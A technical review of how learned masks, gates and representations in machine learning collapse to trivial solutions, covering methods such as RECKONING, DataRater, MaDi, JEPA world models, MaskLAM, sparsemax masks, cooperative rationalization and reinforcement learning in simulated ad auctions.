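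RECKONING learns a separate learning rate for each layer and inner step, rather than a mask over the facts. If all of these rates were zero, the model would store none of the facts. The basic outer loss is the cross-entropy of the answer, −ln p(answer | question), after the inner steps, so with zero learning rates the outer loop would train the model to answer questions without the facts. Chen and colleagues don't report what happens at zero learning rates, but they did train a model on the questions alone. It scored 63% to 64%, well above the one-third expected from uniform guessing, so the questions alone partly predict the answers. A second model, which learned from facts unrelated to its questions, got the same scores.

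When every fact was relevant, the model trained with the basic loss reached between 98.3% and 99.1% accuracy. When Chen and colleagues added all the available distractors, about seven per question, the model did no better than the one that had learned from unrelated facts. They call its performance "essentially random". In the terms used here, it is a trivial solution, because the model matches its blind baseline. The reported scores don't show how this happened. The learning rates may have fallen to zero, or the inner loop may have stored the facts in a form the model couldn't use.

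The remedy adds a second term to the outer loss, which requires the model to recite the relevant facts when it sees the question. A model that stored nothing would have a high loss on this term. If each fact combines one of four names with one of eight properties, for example, guessing gives a loss of ln 32, or about 3.5, per fact. The added term raised accuracy with distractors by about 18 points, to an average of 82.5%. Since the model trained with this term answers more questions correctly, the basic loss probably had a better solution that training failed to find. Higher accuracy doesn't always mean lower cross-entropy, though, so only a comparison of the answer losses could confirm this.

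The repair requires labels marking which facts are relevant to each question, and many applications don't have them. Even with the repair, the model recited exactly the right facts in 71% to 75% of cases when distractors were present, compared with about 98% to 99% without them.

With distractors, a fine-tuned model prompted with both the facts and the question averaged 70.9%, only about 7 points more than the blind baseline, which saw no facts. In the hardest test, which used a larger model of 1.5 billion parameters, prompting reached 65% and RECKONING 70.2%. Chen and colleagues don't report a question-only score for the larger model, but the smaller one reached 64.2% on the same kind of question, so the larger model may have gained very little from the facts in its prompt.

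### Filtering a training corpus

Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, apply learned weights to the texts used to train language models from scratch. A network with 50 million parameters rates each text, and a softmax converts the ratings φ in each batch into weights:

wᵢ = exp(φᵢ) / Σ exp(φⱼ).

The inner loop trains a language model with these weights for two steps. The outer loss is the model's cross-entropy on held-out text from the same collection, so the network learns to give more weight to texts that help the model learn to predict the rest of the collection sooner.

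The weights always sum to one, so they can't all be zero. If they could, the inner steps would leave the language model unchanged, and the outer loss would not change either. For a new model that assigns equal probability to 32,000 tokens, that loss is ln 32,000, or about 10.4 per token. Calian and colleagues report a loss of 2.03 for a one-billion-parameter model trained on filtered text from the Pile, a large and loosely filtered collection. The gap is this wide only for an untrained model. Later in meta-training, skipping a single update would make far less difference to the loss.

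A softmax can still produce a sparse selection. In a batch of 128 texts, a text whose rating is 10 points above all the others receives 99.4% of the weight. Calian and colleagues report no such collapse, and several features of their design discourage it. The ratings come from a network that judges texts by their content, which can single out one text less easily than a separate weight for each example could. The outer loop also averages its updates over eight language models and periodically restarts them, which keeps the ratings from depending on the state of a single model. No experiment isolates the effect of these choices on sparsity.

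The learned weights also don't determine how much data the final model sees, only which texts are removed first. After meta-training, Calian and colleagues discard a fixed share of the lowest-rated texts. They choose this share by training small models with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the data removed and comparing their losses on held-out text. The best share to discard was 10% for C4, a carefully filtered collection of web pages, 50% for a less filtered version of C4, and 75% for the Pile.

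Short horizons seem to have done little harm. Looking two steps ahead worked about as well as looking up to eight, though eight steps is still very short compared with the 48,000 steps that the largest models trained for. The long runs are better evidence. Filtering improved results in 73 of 84 comparisons across data sets, model sizes and tests, and it reduced the computation needed to match a model trained on unfiltered data by up to 46.6%. That figure excludes the computation used to train the rating network, which is about 58% of that needed to train a single billion-parameter model.

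Many of the lowest-rated texts in the Pile were plainly useless, such as garbled characters, scanning errors and long runs of blank space. But non-English text also tended to receive low ratings. More than 97% of the Pile is English, so such text does little to reduce the average held-out loss, even if it is valuable to people who speak the language. Calian and colleagues warn that if the held-out data underrepresent a group, the filter may learn to discard texts that matter to that group.

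## Agents that learn which observations to mask

A reinforcement-learning agent acts on whatever its mask lets through, and its actions determine what it observes next, whereas a filter over training texts works on a collection that already exists. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, chooses an action and collects a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The distractors are background videos or sensor readings unrelated to the task. If the mask blocks everything, the policy still produces actions, but they no longer depend on what happens around the agent.

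### A mask that learns from reward alone

MaDi adds a small mask network to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method with two parts. The critic estimates the value of an action, meaning the total reward that will follow from it, and the actor learns to choose actions with high estimates. The mask network dims parts of the image before the actor or the critic sees it. It has no loss of its own and learns from the critic's error, which in simplified form is

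(Q(s, a) − r − γQ(s′, a′))².

Here Q is the value estimate, s the masked observation, a the action and r the reward. The next observation and action are s′ and a′, and γ is the discount factor, set to 0.99 in these experiments.

A simple case shows how this error keeps the mask open. Suppose a robot arm is on its target in half of all recorded steps, earning 1 per step, and off target in the other half, earning nothing. If the arm stays where it is, a critic that receives the image can learn the exact values, 100 and 0, and has no error. A critic that receives only black must give both situations the same estimate. The best estimate is 50, with an average error of 0.25, which is the variance of the reward. If the arm is on target in only one step out of 1,000, the error with a closed mask drops to 0.001. If the agent has never earned a reward, an estimate of zero has no error with any mask.

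The critic's error does not itself favour hiding pixels either, but MaDi creates that pressure by blending each training image with a random photograph. The same situation appears with different backgrounds while its value stays the same, so dimming the background makes the critic's estimates more accurate. Because the mask starts half open, the mask value for each pixel can move in either direction.

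The main tests used six simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged figure walk. The agents trained for 500,000 steps without distractors, then performed the tasks with unseen videos in the background. On the harder set of videos, MaDi's average return (the total reward in an episode) was 664, compared with 626 for the best rival method and 175 for plain SAC. Training on blended images without a mask gave a return of 481, while using the mask without blended images gave only 183. The mask therefore improved the return substantially only when the training images contained something for it to remove.

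With MaDi, a real robot arm with a camera on its tip also learned to find a red dot on a screen. When videos played behind the dot, the arm received a reward of 0.74 per step near the end of an episode, compared with 0.47 for the next best method. MaDi still outperformed the other methods when the arm was rewarded only close to the dot. This test is easier than it sounds because an arm that has found the dot can keep receiving reward at every step.

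When the researchers replaced the blending with a method that cuts out the background by colour, they occasionally saw completely black masks, which hide the whole observation. *MaDi* does not establish the cause. The average return on the hard videos was still higher with this method (751) than with blending (664), so the average alone would not have revealed the black masks.

### A price on every pixel revealed

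Tomar, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance is Bliss*, put the pressure to hide pixels into the objective. Their method, information gating, mixes each pixel x with random noise ε according to its mask value m,

x′ = mx + (1 − m)ε,

and minimises

task loss(x′) + λ Σ m.

The noise closes the loophole described earlier, in which a network halves its mask values and doubles its weights to compensate, because doubling the weights also doubles the noise. If a pixel varies as much as the noise, a mask value of 0.5 lets through at most 0.35 nats of information about it, and a value of 0.1 at most 0.006.

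The main task loss needs no rewards. The network receives two images from a recording, a few steps apart, and has to pick from a set of candidates the action that the agent took after the first image. With a closed mask it can only guess, which for 128 candidates gives a loss of ln 128, or 4.85. If the network needs 500 pixels from each image to identify the action, the closed mask is the better solution once λ exceeds 4.85/1,000, or about 0.005. Tomar and colleagues found that the mask hid the whole image when λ was too high, and that it hid nothing when λ was too low, so performance fell back to that of the ungated model.

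Models with and without gating were pretrained on recordings of a simulated running cheetah with videos in the background. A policy was then trained to imitate the recorded actions and tested without distractors. With recordings of an expert, the average score was 106.0 with gating and 24.7 without it. Random masks scored 10.8, so hiding pixels is of little use in itself. With recordings of a less skilled agent and the heaviest distractors, the gated model scored lower than the ungated one, at 3.0 compared with 10.7. Each result averages only three runs.

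Tomar and colleagues trained the encoder, the network that processes the image, on complete images as well as gated ones. Without the complete images, the score fell from 106.0 to 49.4. Including them also limits the damage a closed mask could do, because the encoder would still learn from them. The finished policy doesn't use the mask. For both reasons, a good score is weak evidence that the mask is open. Pictures of the masks are better evidence. In a simulated kitchen, they show the robot's gripper and the object it is handling, with most of the rest hidden.

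The same work includes an adversarial version, in which the mask is trained to make the task fail while hiding as little as possible. Without the penalty for hiding, the mask could hide everything, as in ADIOS. A second encoder, which received only what this mask had hidden, scored 96.8, nearly as high as the cooperative version.

Tomar and colleagues also added the pixel penalty to a critic's error, which raised the average score from 12.9 to 40.2. The recordings again came from an expert, so they presumably contained plenty of reward. When rewards are rare, combining the penalty with a critic's error is riskier than MaDi's method. For the arm that is on target once in 1,000 steps, a closed mask adds only 0.001 to the critic's error, so it is optimal as soon as the total penalty for the pixels needed exceeds 0.001. Before the first reward, it is optimal for any positive λ. MaDi doesn't penalize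 pixels, so the lack of reward would leave its mask undetermined instead of closing it.

### A mask fixed before the agent learns

In *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026), the agent receives a list of sensor readings instead of an image. Before the policy starts learning, a procedure called interventional boundary discovery tests which readings respond to the agent's actions and removes the others, so the mask doesn't depend on the task.

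The procedure records 80 runs of 200 steps in which the actions follow smooth waves with some feedback from the observations, then 80 more with random actions. For each reading, it calculates how much the value changes on average over 1, 5 and 10 steps, and compares the two sets of runs with a statistical test. Because it tests many readings, it applies a correction that keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the selected readings at about 5%. The mask is 1 for readings that pass and 0 for the rest. This takes 32,000 steps, about a tenth of the 300,000 the agent then trains for.

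No loss depends on this mask during training, so an optimiser can't make it block every reading. The mask can still block them all if the test is too weak. If only one of 56 readings shows a clear response, that response needs a p-value below 0.0009 to pass.

Liu and colleagues tested the procedure on six simulated tasks with 5 to 24 genuine readings, to which they added 6, 50 or 100 distractors. Some distractors had statistics similar to those of genuine readings, and others drifted over the episode much as rewards do. In a task where an arm reaches for a target, with 6 genuine readings and 50 distractors, SAC's return was 12 without the mask and 929 with it. An agent that received only the genuine readings got 925. Agents with the mask matched agents given only the genuine readings in 11 of 12 settings, though one of the 11 was a hopping task in which every agent failed.

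Methods that pick readings by their statistical association with the actions did badly in the reaching task, with returns of 7 to 12, even though they were given the number of readings to keep. They did badly because a common cause can link a distractor to the actions. In one experiment, a hidden process influenced both the actions and 12 distractors. Choosing readings by mutual information found the genuine ones with an F1 score of 0.919 without this process, but only 0.403 with it. Interventional boundary discovery stayed between 0.93 and 0.95, because random actions break the link to the hidden process.

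The results also suggest that masking a genuine reading is worse than keeping a distractor. In the reaching task with 100 distractors, the procedure kept all six genuine readings and about one distractor, and the return was still 907. A rival method that had to choose exactly six readings from a list with 50 distractors chose two distractors in place of two genuine readings, and its return was 28. The loss of those genuine readings is a more likely explanation for the low return than the presence of the two distractors, which Liu and colleagues blame, because the extra distractor did so little harm in the harder setting.

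The standard test measures how much a reading changes from step to step, so it misses readings whose average level shifts while their step-to-step changes look the same. When Liu and colleagues added six such readings to the reaching task, the standard test detected none of them, while a second test on the average level detected all six. The researchers recommend using both tests when nobody knows how the readings behave.

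A more basic limit is that the definition keeps only what the agent can affect. A car's steering and brakes don't affect a traffic light, so the procedure would hide the light's colour from the driving agent. The experiments don't test this, because Liu and colleagues treat every genuine reading as one that the actions can affect. Unlike a mask fixed in advance, MaDi's mask can be corrected during training, because hiding the light would raise the critic's error if it led to penalties that the critic could no longer predict.

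### Predictions that succeed because nothing varies

Some agents learn how their environment works before anyone gives them a task, and so without reward. They build a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions. Predicting whole images uses a lot of the model's capacity on irrelevant detail, so many recent world models predict a summary instead. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder f turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a predictor g estimates the next embedding from the current one and the action. The loss is

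‖g(f(xₜ), aₜ) − f(xₜ₊₁)‖².

*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) describes the trivial solution, in which the encoder gives every image the same embedding c and the predictor always outputs c. The loss is then exactly zero, the lowest possible squared error, so this is a global optimum. Researchers call it representation collapse. The network can also approach it gradually, since shrinking all embeddings and predictions to a tenth of their size cuts the loss by a factor of 100 without making the predictions any better. A critic can't shrink its rewards this way because they come from the environment, whereas a JEPA's target comes from the encoder being trained.

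*The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) lists the usual ways to prevent the encoder from learning a constant embedding. One is to compute the target f(xₜ₊₁) with a slowly changing copy of the encoder and stop the gradient there, so the training step can't reduce the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. A constant embedding still has zero loss, but the stopped gradient makes it harder to reach.

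Variance terms change the training objective. A typical one, from VICReg, adds a penalty when the standard deviation of an embedding dimension across a batch of images falls below 1, and the penalty is largest when the embedding is constant. A second term, on covariance, keeps the dimensions from all carrying the same information. *LeWorldModel* (2026) replaces such combinations with a single penalty that pushes the distribution of embeddings towards a bell curve in all directions. Other world models keep a pretrained encoder fixed, so it can't collapse. *Sensorimotor World Models* requires the embeddings to contain enough information to recover the agent's actions, which a constant embedding lacks.

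Reconstruction prevents full collapse by using a target that the network can't change. A masked autoencoder hides most of an image, typically 75%, and learns to fill in the missing pixels from the rest. *How Mask Matters* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2022) proves that if the encoder gives every image the same embedding, the loss is at least the variance of the hidden pixels. For example, if half of the hidden pixels are white (1) and half are black (0), the best constant answer is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25.

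Embeddings may still collapse partially, differing from image to image but varying in only a few directions. Zhang and colleagues measured the effective number of directions during training on photographs from 100 classes and found that it kept falling. They then added a term that penalises similarity between the embeddings of unrelated images, which raised the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the embeddings from 61.2% to 67.5%. When they retrained the whole network for classification, however, accuracy was 86.9% without the term and 86.8% with it. Partial collapse therefore matters mostly for systems that use the embeddings without retraining the network. Making the term's weight ten times as large reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 45.1%.

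Training a network to reconstruct images doesn't make it favor relevant features either. Without masking, the same kind of autoencoder still had to reproduce its images, but the linear classifier reached only 17.4% accuracy with it. A network that has to fill in every missing pixel also has to represent the background.

### When the background supplies the variety

Terms that require variety can fail in a similar way, because they don't restrict what varies. In *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm that moves a cube. They replaced the distant background with a random photograph that changed between episodes but not within them, and left the robot, the cube and the physics unchanged. *LeWorldModel* reached its goal in 74% of attempts with the original background, but a model trained with the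 photographs reached it in only 52%.

The photographs make it easy to satisfy both parts of *LeWorldModel*'s objective. An embedding that encodes only the photograph is perfectly predictable within an episode, because the photograph doesn't change, and it varies enough across a batch of images from many episodes to meet the penalty on the distribution. Chen and colleagues call this static collapse. In their plots, the embeddings of each episode form a tight cluster even though the arm and the cube are in very different positions. The embeddings vary across the batch, but once the photograph is known, they contain little further information about the robot. Variance over the whole batch doesn't measure this information conditional on the background, which is what matters under the earlier definition.

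Their remedy compares images from the same episode. The model predicts how the embedding will change, and the loss is low when this prediction resembles the change to the true next image more than the changes to other images from that episode. An encoder that represents only the photograph gives all candidates the same score, so its loss with one correct image and seven others is ln 8, or 2.08. Some of the other images may show nearly the same movement as the correct one, so the method gives them partial credit according to how similarly the pixels moved.

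This raised the success rate with random backgrounds from 52% to 78%. On a second benchmark, where the arm handles objects in a cluttered scene, success rose from 14% to 54%. Results on four other benchmarks stayed about the same. However, the backgrounds in the cube experiment never moved during an episode. A video playing behind the robot could weaken both parts of the method, because it would differ between candidates and add its own motion to the comparison.

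Even a varied embedding of the right objects may be useless for planning. A planner chooses actions that bring the predicted embedding close to the goal's embedding, so distances between embeddings have to reflect differences between the states they represent. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* reports that models with a slow target, VICReg or *LeWorldModel*'s penalty all avoided collapse but mixed tipped cups with upright ones. A planner using these distances could treat a tipped cup as a success. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) and *PhyLatent* (2026) criticize statistics that describe the embeddings only as a whole for the same reason.

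### Distances between states when rewards are absent

An older idea gives distances a meaning through rewards and their consequences. Two states are bisimilar if they yield the same rewards now and lead to states that are again bisimilar. A background then makes no difference, because it affects neither the rewards nor what happens next. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, give the distance between two states z and z′ under a fixed policy as

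d(z, z′) = |r(z) − r(z′)| + γW(z, z′),

where r is the expected reward and γ is again a discount factor below 1. W is the distance between the states that follow z and those that follow z′. It uses d itself as the measure, so the definition refers back to itself.

If all rewards are zero, only the second term remains. Let D be the largest distance between any two states. The states that follow can't be further apart than D, so D can be at most γD. Since γ is below 1, D must be zero, which makes all states equal. Computing the distances iteratively from nonzero starting values leads to the same result. With γ = 0.9, a largest distance of 10 shrinks to at most 9 after one round, 8.1 after two, and less than 0.001 after 88.

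Rare rewards have nearly the same effect. A difference in reward 50 steps ahead adds only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, to the distance. An agent that has not yet found any reward has only zeros to learn from, so an encoder trained to match these distances would merge all states, including those the agent must tell apart to reach the reward.

Toso and colleagues deliberately leave out the reward term because they want a world model that works for tasks nobody has specified yet. They argue that the second term alone gives a meaningful comparison, since it groups states that develop in similar ways. But by the argument above, if the model's predictions are accurate, the encoder can satisfy that term exactly only by merging all states. They acknowledge that mapping every state to one point minimises this part of the loss, so their method needs the variance requirement they add to prevent it.

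Ordinary VICReg may not be enough for this, as they also point out. They start from pretrained image encoders, in which the direction of greatest variation mostly reflects the background and scene layout. VICReg requires every dimension to vary, which could preserve the background that the method is supposed to remove. Their version requires variation only in directions that the background doesn't dominate. In a maze task and an object-pushing task, their model performed better with new backgrounds than a world model built directly on the pretrained features, and its embeddings were up to ten times smaller.

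### A mask supplied from outside

Videos of people and robots seldom come with a record of the actions taken. A latent action model is designed to infer those actions from the images. One network takes two successive frames and compresses the difference into a short code, the latent action. A second network predicts the second frame from only the first frame and the code. The code has to describe what the agent did and, if the background also moves, how the background changed, because the second network has no other source for that information.

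Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, change only which pixels count. Their method, MaskLAM, gets a mask M of the agent from SAM 2.1, an existing model that outlines objects in images. Someone draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and SAM follows it through the video. The loss is

‖M(ô − o)‖² / ΣM,

where o is the true next frame and ô the predicted one. Errors in the background are multiplied by zero, so the code gains nothing by describing it. The learner can't alter M. If it could, it would have a reason to choose whichever pixels were easiest to predict, much as a selective classifier without a coverage target prefers its easiest examples.

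The tests covered four simulated movement tasks, in which the camera also shook and colours changed, and ten robot-arm tasks. The table gives results with distractors. The error measures how poorly a linear formula recovers the true actions from the latent ones, and always guessing the average action would give an error of 1. Return and success are percentages of what the expert in the videos achieved.

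| Method | Error, movement | Return, movement | Error, arm | Success, arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask (LAPO) | 0.51 | 7.6 | 0.31 | 63.6 |
| Separate code for each object (LAPO-Slots) | 0.66 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 82.7 |
| MaskLAM, exact mask from the simulator | 0.21 | 37.8 | 0.09 | 84.3 |
| MaskLAM, mask from SAM | 0.23 | 35.8 | 0.09 | 83.2 |
| Training with action labels (LAOM-Labels) | 0.22 | 56.6 | 0.14 | 78.1 |

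With the exact mask, the error in the latent actions for the movement tasks was about the same with and without distractors. The policies recovered less well, since the return without distractors was 51.3%, possibly because the policy trains afterwards and still receives the full image. In the arm tasks, LAPO-Slots had nearly the same success rate as MaskLAM despite a much larger error, so better latent actions don't always lead to better policies.

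MaskLAM also gives its networks the mask as an additional input and sometimes compares frames several steps apart. But removing only the loss mask more than doubled the error. Fechner and colleagues found that hiding the background in the input worked about as well as leaving it out of the loss. They still prefer masking the loss because the input then includes objects outside the mask. On an escalator, for instance, a person's movement depends partly on the stairs, which an input mask around the person would hide.

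This difference matters most when the mask is wrong. If SAM fails to outline part of a robot's gripper, a mask on the loss removes those pixels from the training signal, but the networks still receive them as input. A mask on the input would remove them from that too, just as interventional boundary discovery removes a reading it wrongly rejects. In the arm tasks, Fechner and colleagues shrank or expanded the exact masks by up to three pixels, which lowered their overlap with the true outline to as little as 0.4. The error still remained below that of all the methods without action labels. In the movement tasks, covering up to 75% of the agent hardly changed the error, whereas the error more than doubled without the masked loss.

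All these damaged masks were still in the right place, but SAM can also lose track of the agent and follow something else. Fechner and colleagues list this among SAM's known failures but did not simulate it. If SAM followed a passer-by instead of the robot, the latent actions would describe the passer-by, and the loss could be as low as with the correct mask. The learner can't mask out everything to lower its loss, but it also can't use the loss to discover that the mask is wrong. Checking the latent actions against recorded ones would reveal the mistake. MaskLAM already needs some recorded actions to turn its latent actions into commands, and in the arm tasks about 2,000 were enough for nearly its best performance.

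## Why training stays with a closed mask when an open one would score better

A learned mask can stay closed even when opening it would lower the loss. Gradient training makes small changes based on evidence about which ones help, and a closed mask removes much of that evidence.

### No gradient through a closed gate

Suppose a model multiplies an input x by a mask value m and a weight w, so its prediction is a = wmx. If δ is the derivative of the loss L with respect to a, the chain rule gives

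∂L/∂w = δmx and ∂L/∂m = δwx.

When m is zero, the derivative for w is zero, so the model can't learn how to use the masked input. The derivative for m depends on w. If w already has a useful value, a gradient step opens the mask. If w has the wrong sign, the step lowers m. If w is also zero, neither value changes, although raising both together would reduce the loss.

Most masks add another obstacle because they compute m from a score s with the sigmoid function, m = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The derivative for s then contains the extra factor m(1 − m). Suppose x = w = 1 and the loss is ½(a − 1)². With a half-open mask, the derivative for s has a size of 0.125. At m = 0.01 the error is almost twice as large, but the derivative is only 0.0098. A change in s also changes m very little at this point, so the time needed to reopen a nearly closed mask grows roughly as 1/m. Starting from 0.001 takes about ten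 times as long as starting from 0.01.

In the experiments of Che and colleagues, language models that stopped answering questions were slow to recover for the same reason, except that m was the probability of answering. The factor m(1 − m) is largest at m = 0.5, where MaDi starts its masks.

### Masks that shrink under sparsemax

A sigmoid never quite reaches zero, so a gate built on it can reopen eventually. Some masks do reach zero. Martins and Astudillo introduced one way to compute them, sparsemax, in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016). Like a softmax, it turns scores into weights that sum to one, but it can set many of the weights to exactly zero. *Efficient Marginalization of Discrete and Structured Latent Variables via Sparsity* (2020) gives each weight as

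max(sᵢ − τ, 0),

where the threshold τ takes whatever value makes the weights sum to one. For scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, τ is 0.4 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Raising the third score to 0.3 changes nothing, so its gradient is zero. A softmax would give the third input a weight of 0.18, and its score would still receive a gradient.

*Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) gives the derivatives of the weights with respect to the scores. If k inputs have nonzero weights, the derivative of each of these weights is 1 − 1/k with respect to its own score and −1/k with respect to the score of any other input with nonzero weight. All derivatives that involve an input with zero weight are zero.

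An excluded input therefore can't return under plain gradient descent. The derivatives of each weight add up to zero across the kept scores, so a step that raises some of these scores lowers others by the same total. The threshold is (sum of the kept scores − 1)/k, so it doesn't move while the same inputs are kept. When one drops out, the threshold stays the same or rises. In the example, training might move the first two scores to 1.5 and 0.3, which turns the mask into 1, 0, 0. Now k is 1 and the only remaining derivative is 1 − 1/1 = 0, so the mask stays fixed on a single input.

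The argument assumes that each score is trained as its own parameter. An input can return if a network computes the scores from shared weights, or if the optimizer scales each score's step separately, as Adam does. But the support, the set of inputs with nonzero weights, also shrinks in practice. Dong and Arık (2023), in *SLM*, call this support collapse. They trained a mask to choose 30 of 100 features in a data set of 1,000 examples. With ordinary sparsemax, the number of features kept fell well below 10 within 15 epochs.

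They fix this by multiplying all the scores by a common number before applying sparsemax, and they recalculate that number at every step so that the mask keeps the required number of features. Multiplying by a number below 1 narrows the gaps between scores. For example, multiplying 1.5, 0.3 and 0.1 by 0.75 changes the mask from 1, 0, 0 to 0.95, 0.05, 0, and the second input receives a gradient again. With this rescaling, the mask consistently kept 30 features.

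Dong and Arık also start with every feature in the mask and reduce the number in five stages during the first half of training, so the predictor can learn from all the features before the mask removes any. This gradual reduction improved performance. On images of handwritten digits, the full method reached 95.3% accuracy with 50 of the 784 pixels, compared with 92.8% for a model that used them all.

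Rescaling controls how many features survive, but it doesn't ensure they are the right ones. A useful feature in 31st place still gets no gradient, so it can enter the mask only if the scores above it change. The designer also has to guess the right number of features, as with a coverage target. Because sparsemax weights sum to one, the mask can never close completely. It typically fails by settling on a few poor inputs, much like the sparse example weights of Ivanova and Ablin.

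### A predictor that has never seen the better selection

Selective rationalization has a similar problem that doesn't depend on the mask's formula. The predictor learns only from the words that the generator passes on, so it learns to use those words well but not the rest. If the generator then switches to a better selection, the prediction gets worse, and training pushes the generator back to its old selection. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) named this problem "interlocking".

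Its example is a text of two sentences, the first more informative than the second. The generator passes on one sentence, and the predictor specialises in one of the two. The table gives the payoff (the negative of the loss), which is the same for both networks.

| | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Generator selects sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

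The best payoff is −1, when both networks use sentence 1. If both start with sentence 2, the payoff is −2. From there, it drops to −10 if only the generator switches and to −20 if only the predictor switches. Neither network can improve the payoff alone, so both stay with sentence 2.

The objective has this shape because, for any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in the probability π that the generator selects sentence 1. With the numbers in the table, a predictor trained on sentence 1 has a loss of 20 − 19π, and one trained on sentence 2 has a loss of 2 + 8π. If the predictor always adapts to the generator, the loss is the lower of the two lines. It starts at 2 when π = 0, rises to 7.3 at π = 2/3 and falls to 1 at π = 1. The minimum of a set of straight lines is always concave, so its low points are at the ends. A generator that starts with π below 2/3 moves towards 0,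 where it always picks the worse sentence.

A predictor that handled both sentences well would remove the bulge. Its loss would fall steadily from 2 to 1, and the generator would move to sentence 1 from any starting point. But a predictor that only receives sentence 2 cannot learn to handle sentence 1 that well.

The remedy, called A2R, adds a second predictor that receives the whole text. The generator gives each sentence an attention weight between 0 and 1, and the second predictor receives every sentence scaled by its weight, while the ordinary predictor still receives only the selected sentences. The generator learns from the second predictor's loss plus a penalty for disagreement between the two predictors. Under certain assumptions, the loss with attention is convex, so it has no bad corner solutions. Attention alone would not be enough, because its best solution usually spreads the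 weight over several sentences and may even give more weight to the less informative one, so only the ordinary predictor remains in use after training. Computing the attention with sparsemax would bring the problem back, because the second predictor would no longer receive sentences with zero weight.

To test A2R, the researchers deliberately created interlocking. They first trained the predictor for several epochs on only the first sentence of each beer review, which is usually about the beer's appearance. They then trained the whole system to judge aroma or palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). The first sentence contained the human-marked evidence in at most 0.5% of test reviews. In the table, overlap is the F1 score between the selected words and the marked ones.

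| Task and epochs on first sentences | Overlap, standard | Overlap, A2R | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, none | 65.9 | 70.0 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| Aroma, 10 | 61.5 | 69.2 | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| Aroma, 20 | 11.0 | 46.3 | 76.8 | 80.0 |
| Palate, none | 51.0 | 58.0 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| Palate, 10 | 5.5 | 45.5 | 77.3 | 82.8 |
| Palate, 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 75.6 | 76.7 |

A2R recovered from most of the bad starts, but not from 20 epochs of pre-training on the palate task, where it selected the first sentence in 97% of reviews. Attention alone, which in theory can't interlock, failed in the same way. The researchers suspect that the long pre-training had left the predictor with hardly any gradient, which would make this a closed-gate problem rather than interlocking. The standard method lost nearly all its overlap on the palate task but only about eight points of accuracy, so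 accuracy is a poor measure of the damage.

In another test, the researchers put a comma or a full stop before the first sentence, chosen to match the review's label 75% of the time. The punctuation predicted the label less well than the real evidence, but it was easier to learn. On the palate task, the standard method selected the first sentence in every review and had an overlap of 0.6, compared with 47.9 for A2R. The researchers had put this code in the data themselves, whereas in degeneration the generator creates it.

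*Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2024) completely separates the training of the two networks. Its method, GenSPP, keeps a population of generators. It freezes each one, trains a new predictor from scratch on its selections, and scores the pair on accuracy and on how short and connected the selections are. It then exchanges parameters between high-scoring generators, makes small random changes to produce further variants, and repeats the cycle. Because each predictor is new, it has not adapted to earlier selections and does not put a better one at a disadvantage.

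On artificial 20-letter strings whose class was determined by a three-letter pattern, GenSPP's overlap was 76.0, compared with 65.7 for the best of four rival methods. On social-media posts labelled for hate speech, its overlap was 42.6, compared with 36.2, but its classification score was lower than the best rival's, at 69.7 against 73.9. GenSPP also learned to select nothing from posts without hate speech. The predictor can infer the class from an empty selection, much as it can from a comma in degeneration, though Ruggeri and Signorelli count this flexibility as an advantage.

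They also tested recovery from a bad start by training a generator to signal the class through its choice of the first word. On the hate-speech posts, the overlap scores of three of the four rival methods fell from about 30 to between 7 and 14, and the fourth reached 34.3. GenSPP still reached 42.8. However, only one member of its initial population had been trained this way, and the others started at random, so the search had many other starting points. GenSPP also took about 78 minutes per run on the posts, compared with 4 for the rivals, even though the networks were small and no post was longer than 30 tokens.

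### When every return is zero

Even without a mask, a reinforcement-learning agent can lose its training signal by settling on actions that always earn nothing. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, studied this in simulated auctions for advertising space, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The learner bids in five auctions per episode against a rival that always bids 5. The learner pays for each win immediately and receives the value of the advertising at the end. The best policy is to bid just above 5, and the maximum reward is 25. A learner that loses all five auctions pays nothing and gets a reward of zero.

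Each epoch consists of 50 episodes followed by one update. REINFORCE, the simplest method tested, updates the policy in the direction

Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) Gₜ,

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the bid made at step t and Gₜ is the total reward from that step on. An episode without a win has a G of zero throughout and adds nothing to the sum. If all 50 episodes are like this, the update is exactly zero.

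The policy draws its bids from a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 0.5, as at the start of the experiments, and the mean bid is 4, about 2.3% of bids exceed 5, which gives the learner around six winning bids per epoch to learn from. If the mean slips to 3, it can expect one winning bid in about 125 epochs. One update that is slightly too large can therefore move the policy from profitable bids to a region from which it is very unlikely to recover.

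Kumar and colleagues started most runs with a mean bid of 10, so the learner won from the beginning. They tried three learning rates with three random seeds each. The table shows how many runs averaged a reward of at least 5 over the last 100 epochs, which is a fairly lenient standard. A baseline is a learned estimate of the expected return, which the method subtracts from G. The actor-critic method instead evaluates each action with a critic that estimates the value of the state the action leads to.

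| Change to training | REINFORCE | REINFORCE with baseline | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Capped updates | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Smooth outputs | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Capping an update means rescaling it so that the parameters never move further than a fixed distance. This was enough for REINFORCE to succeed in every run, and those runs were twice as long as the others.

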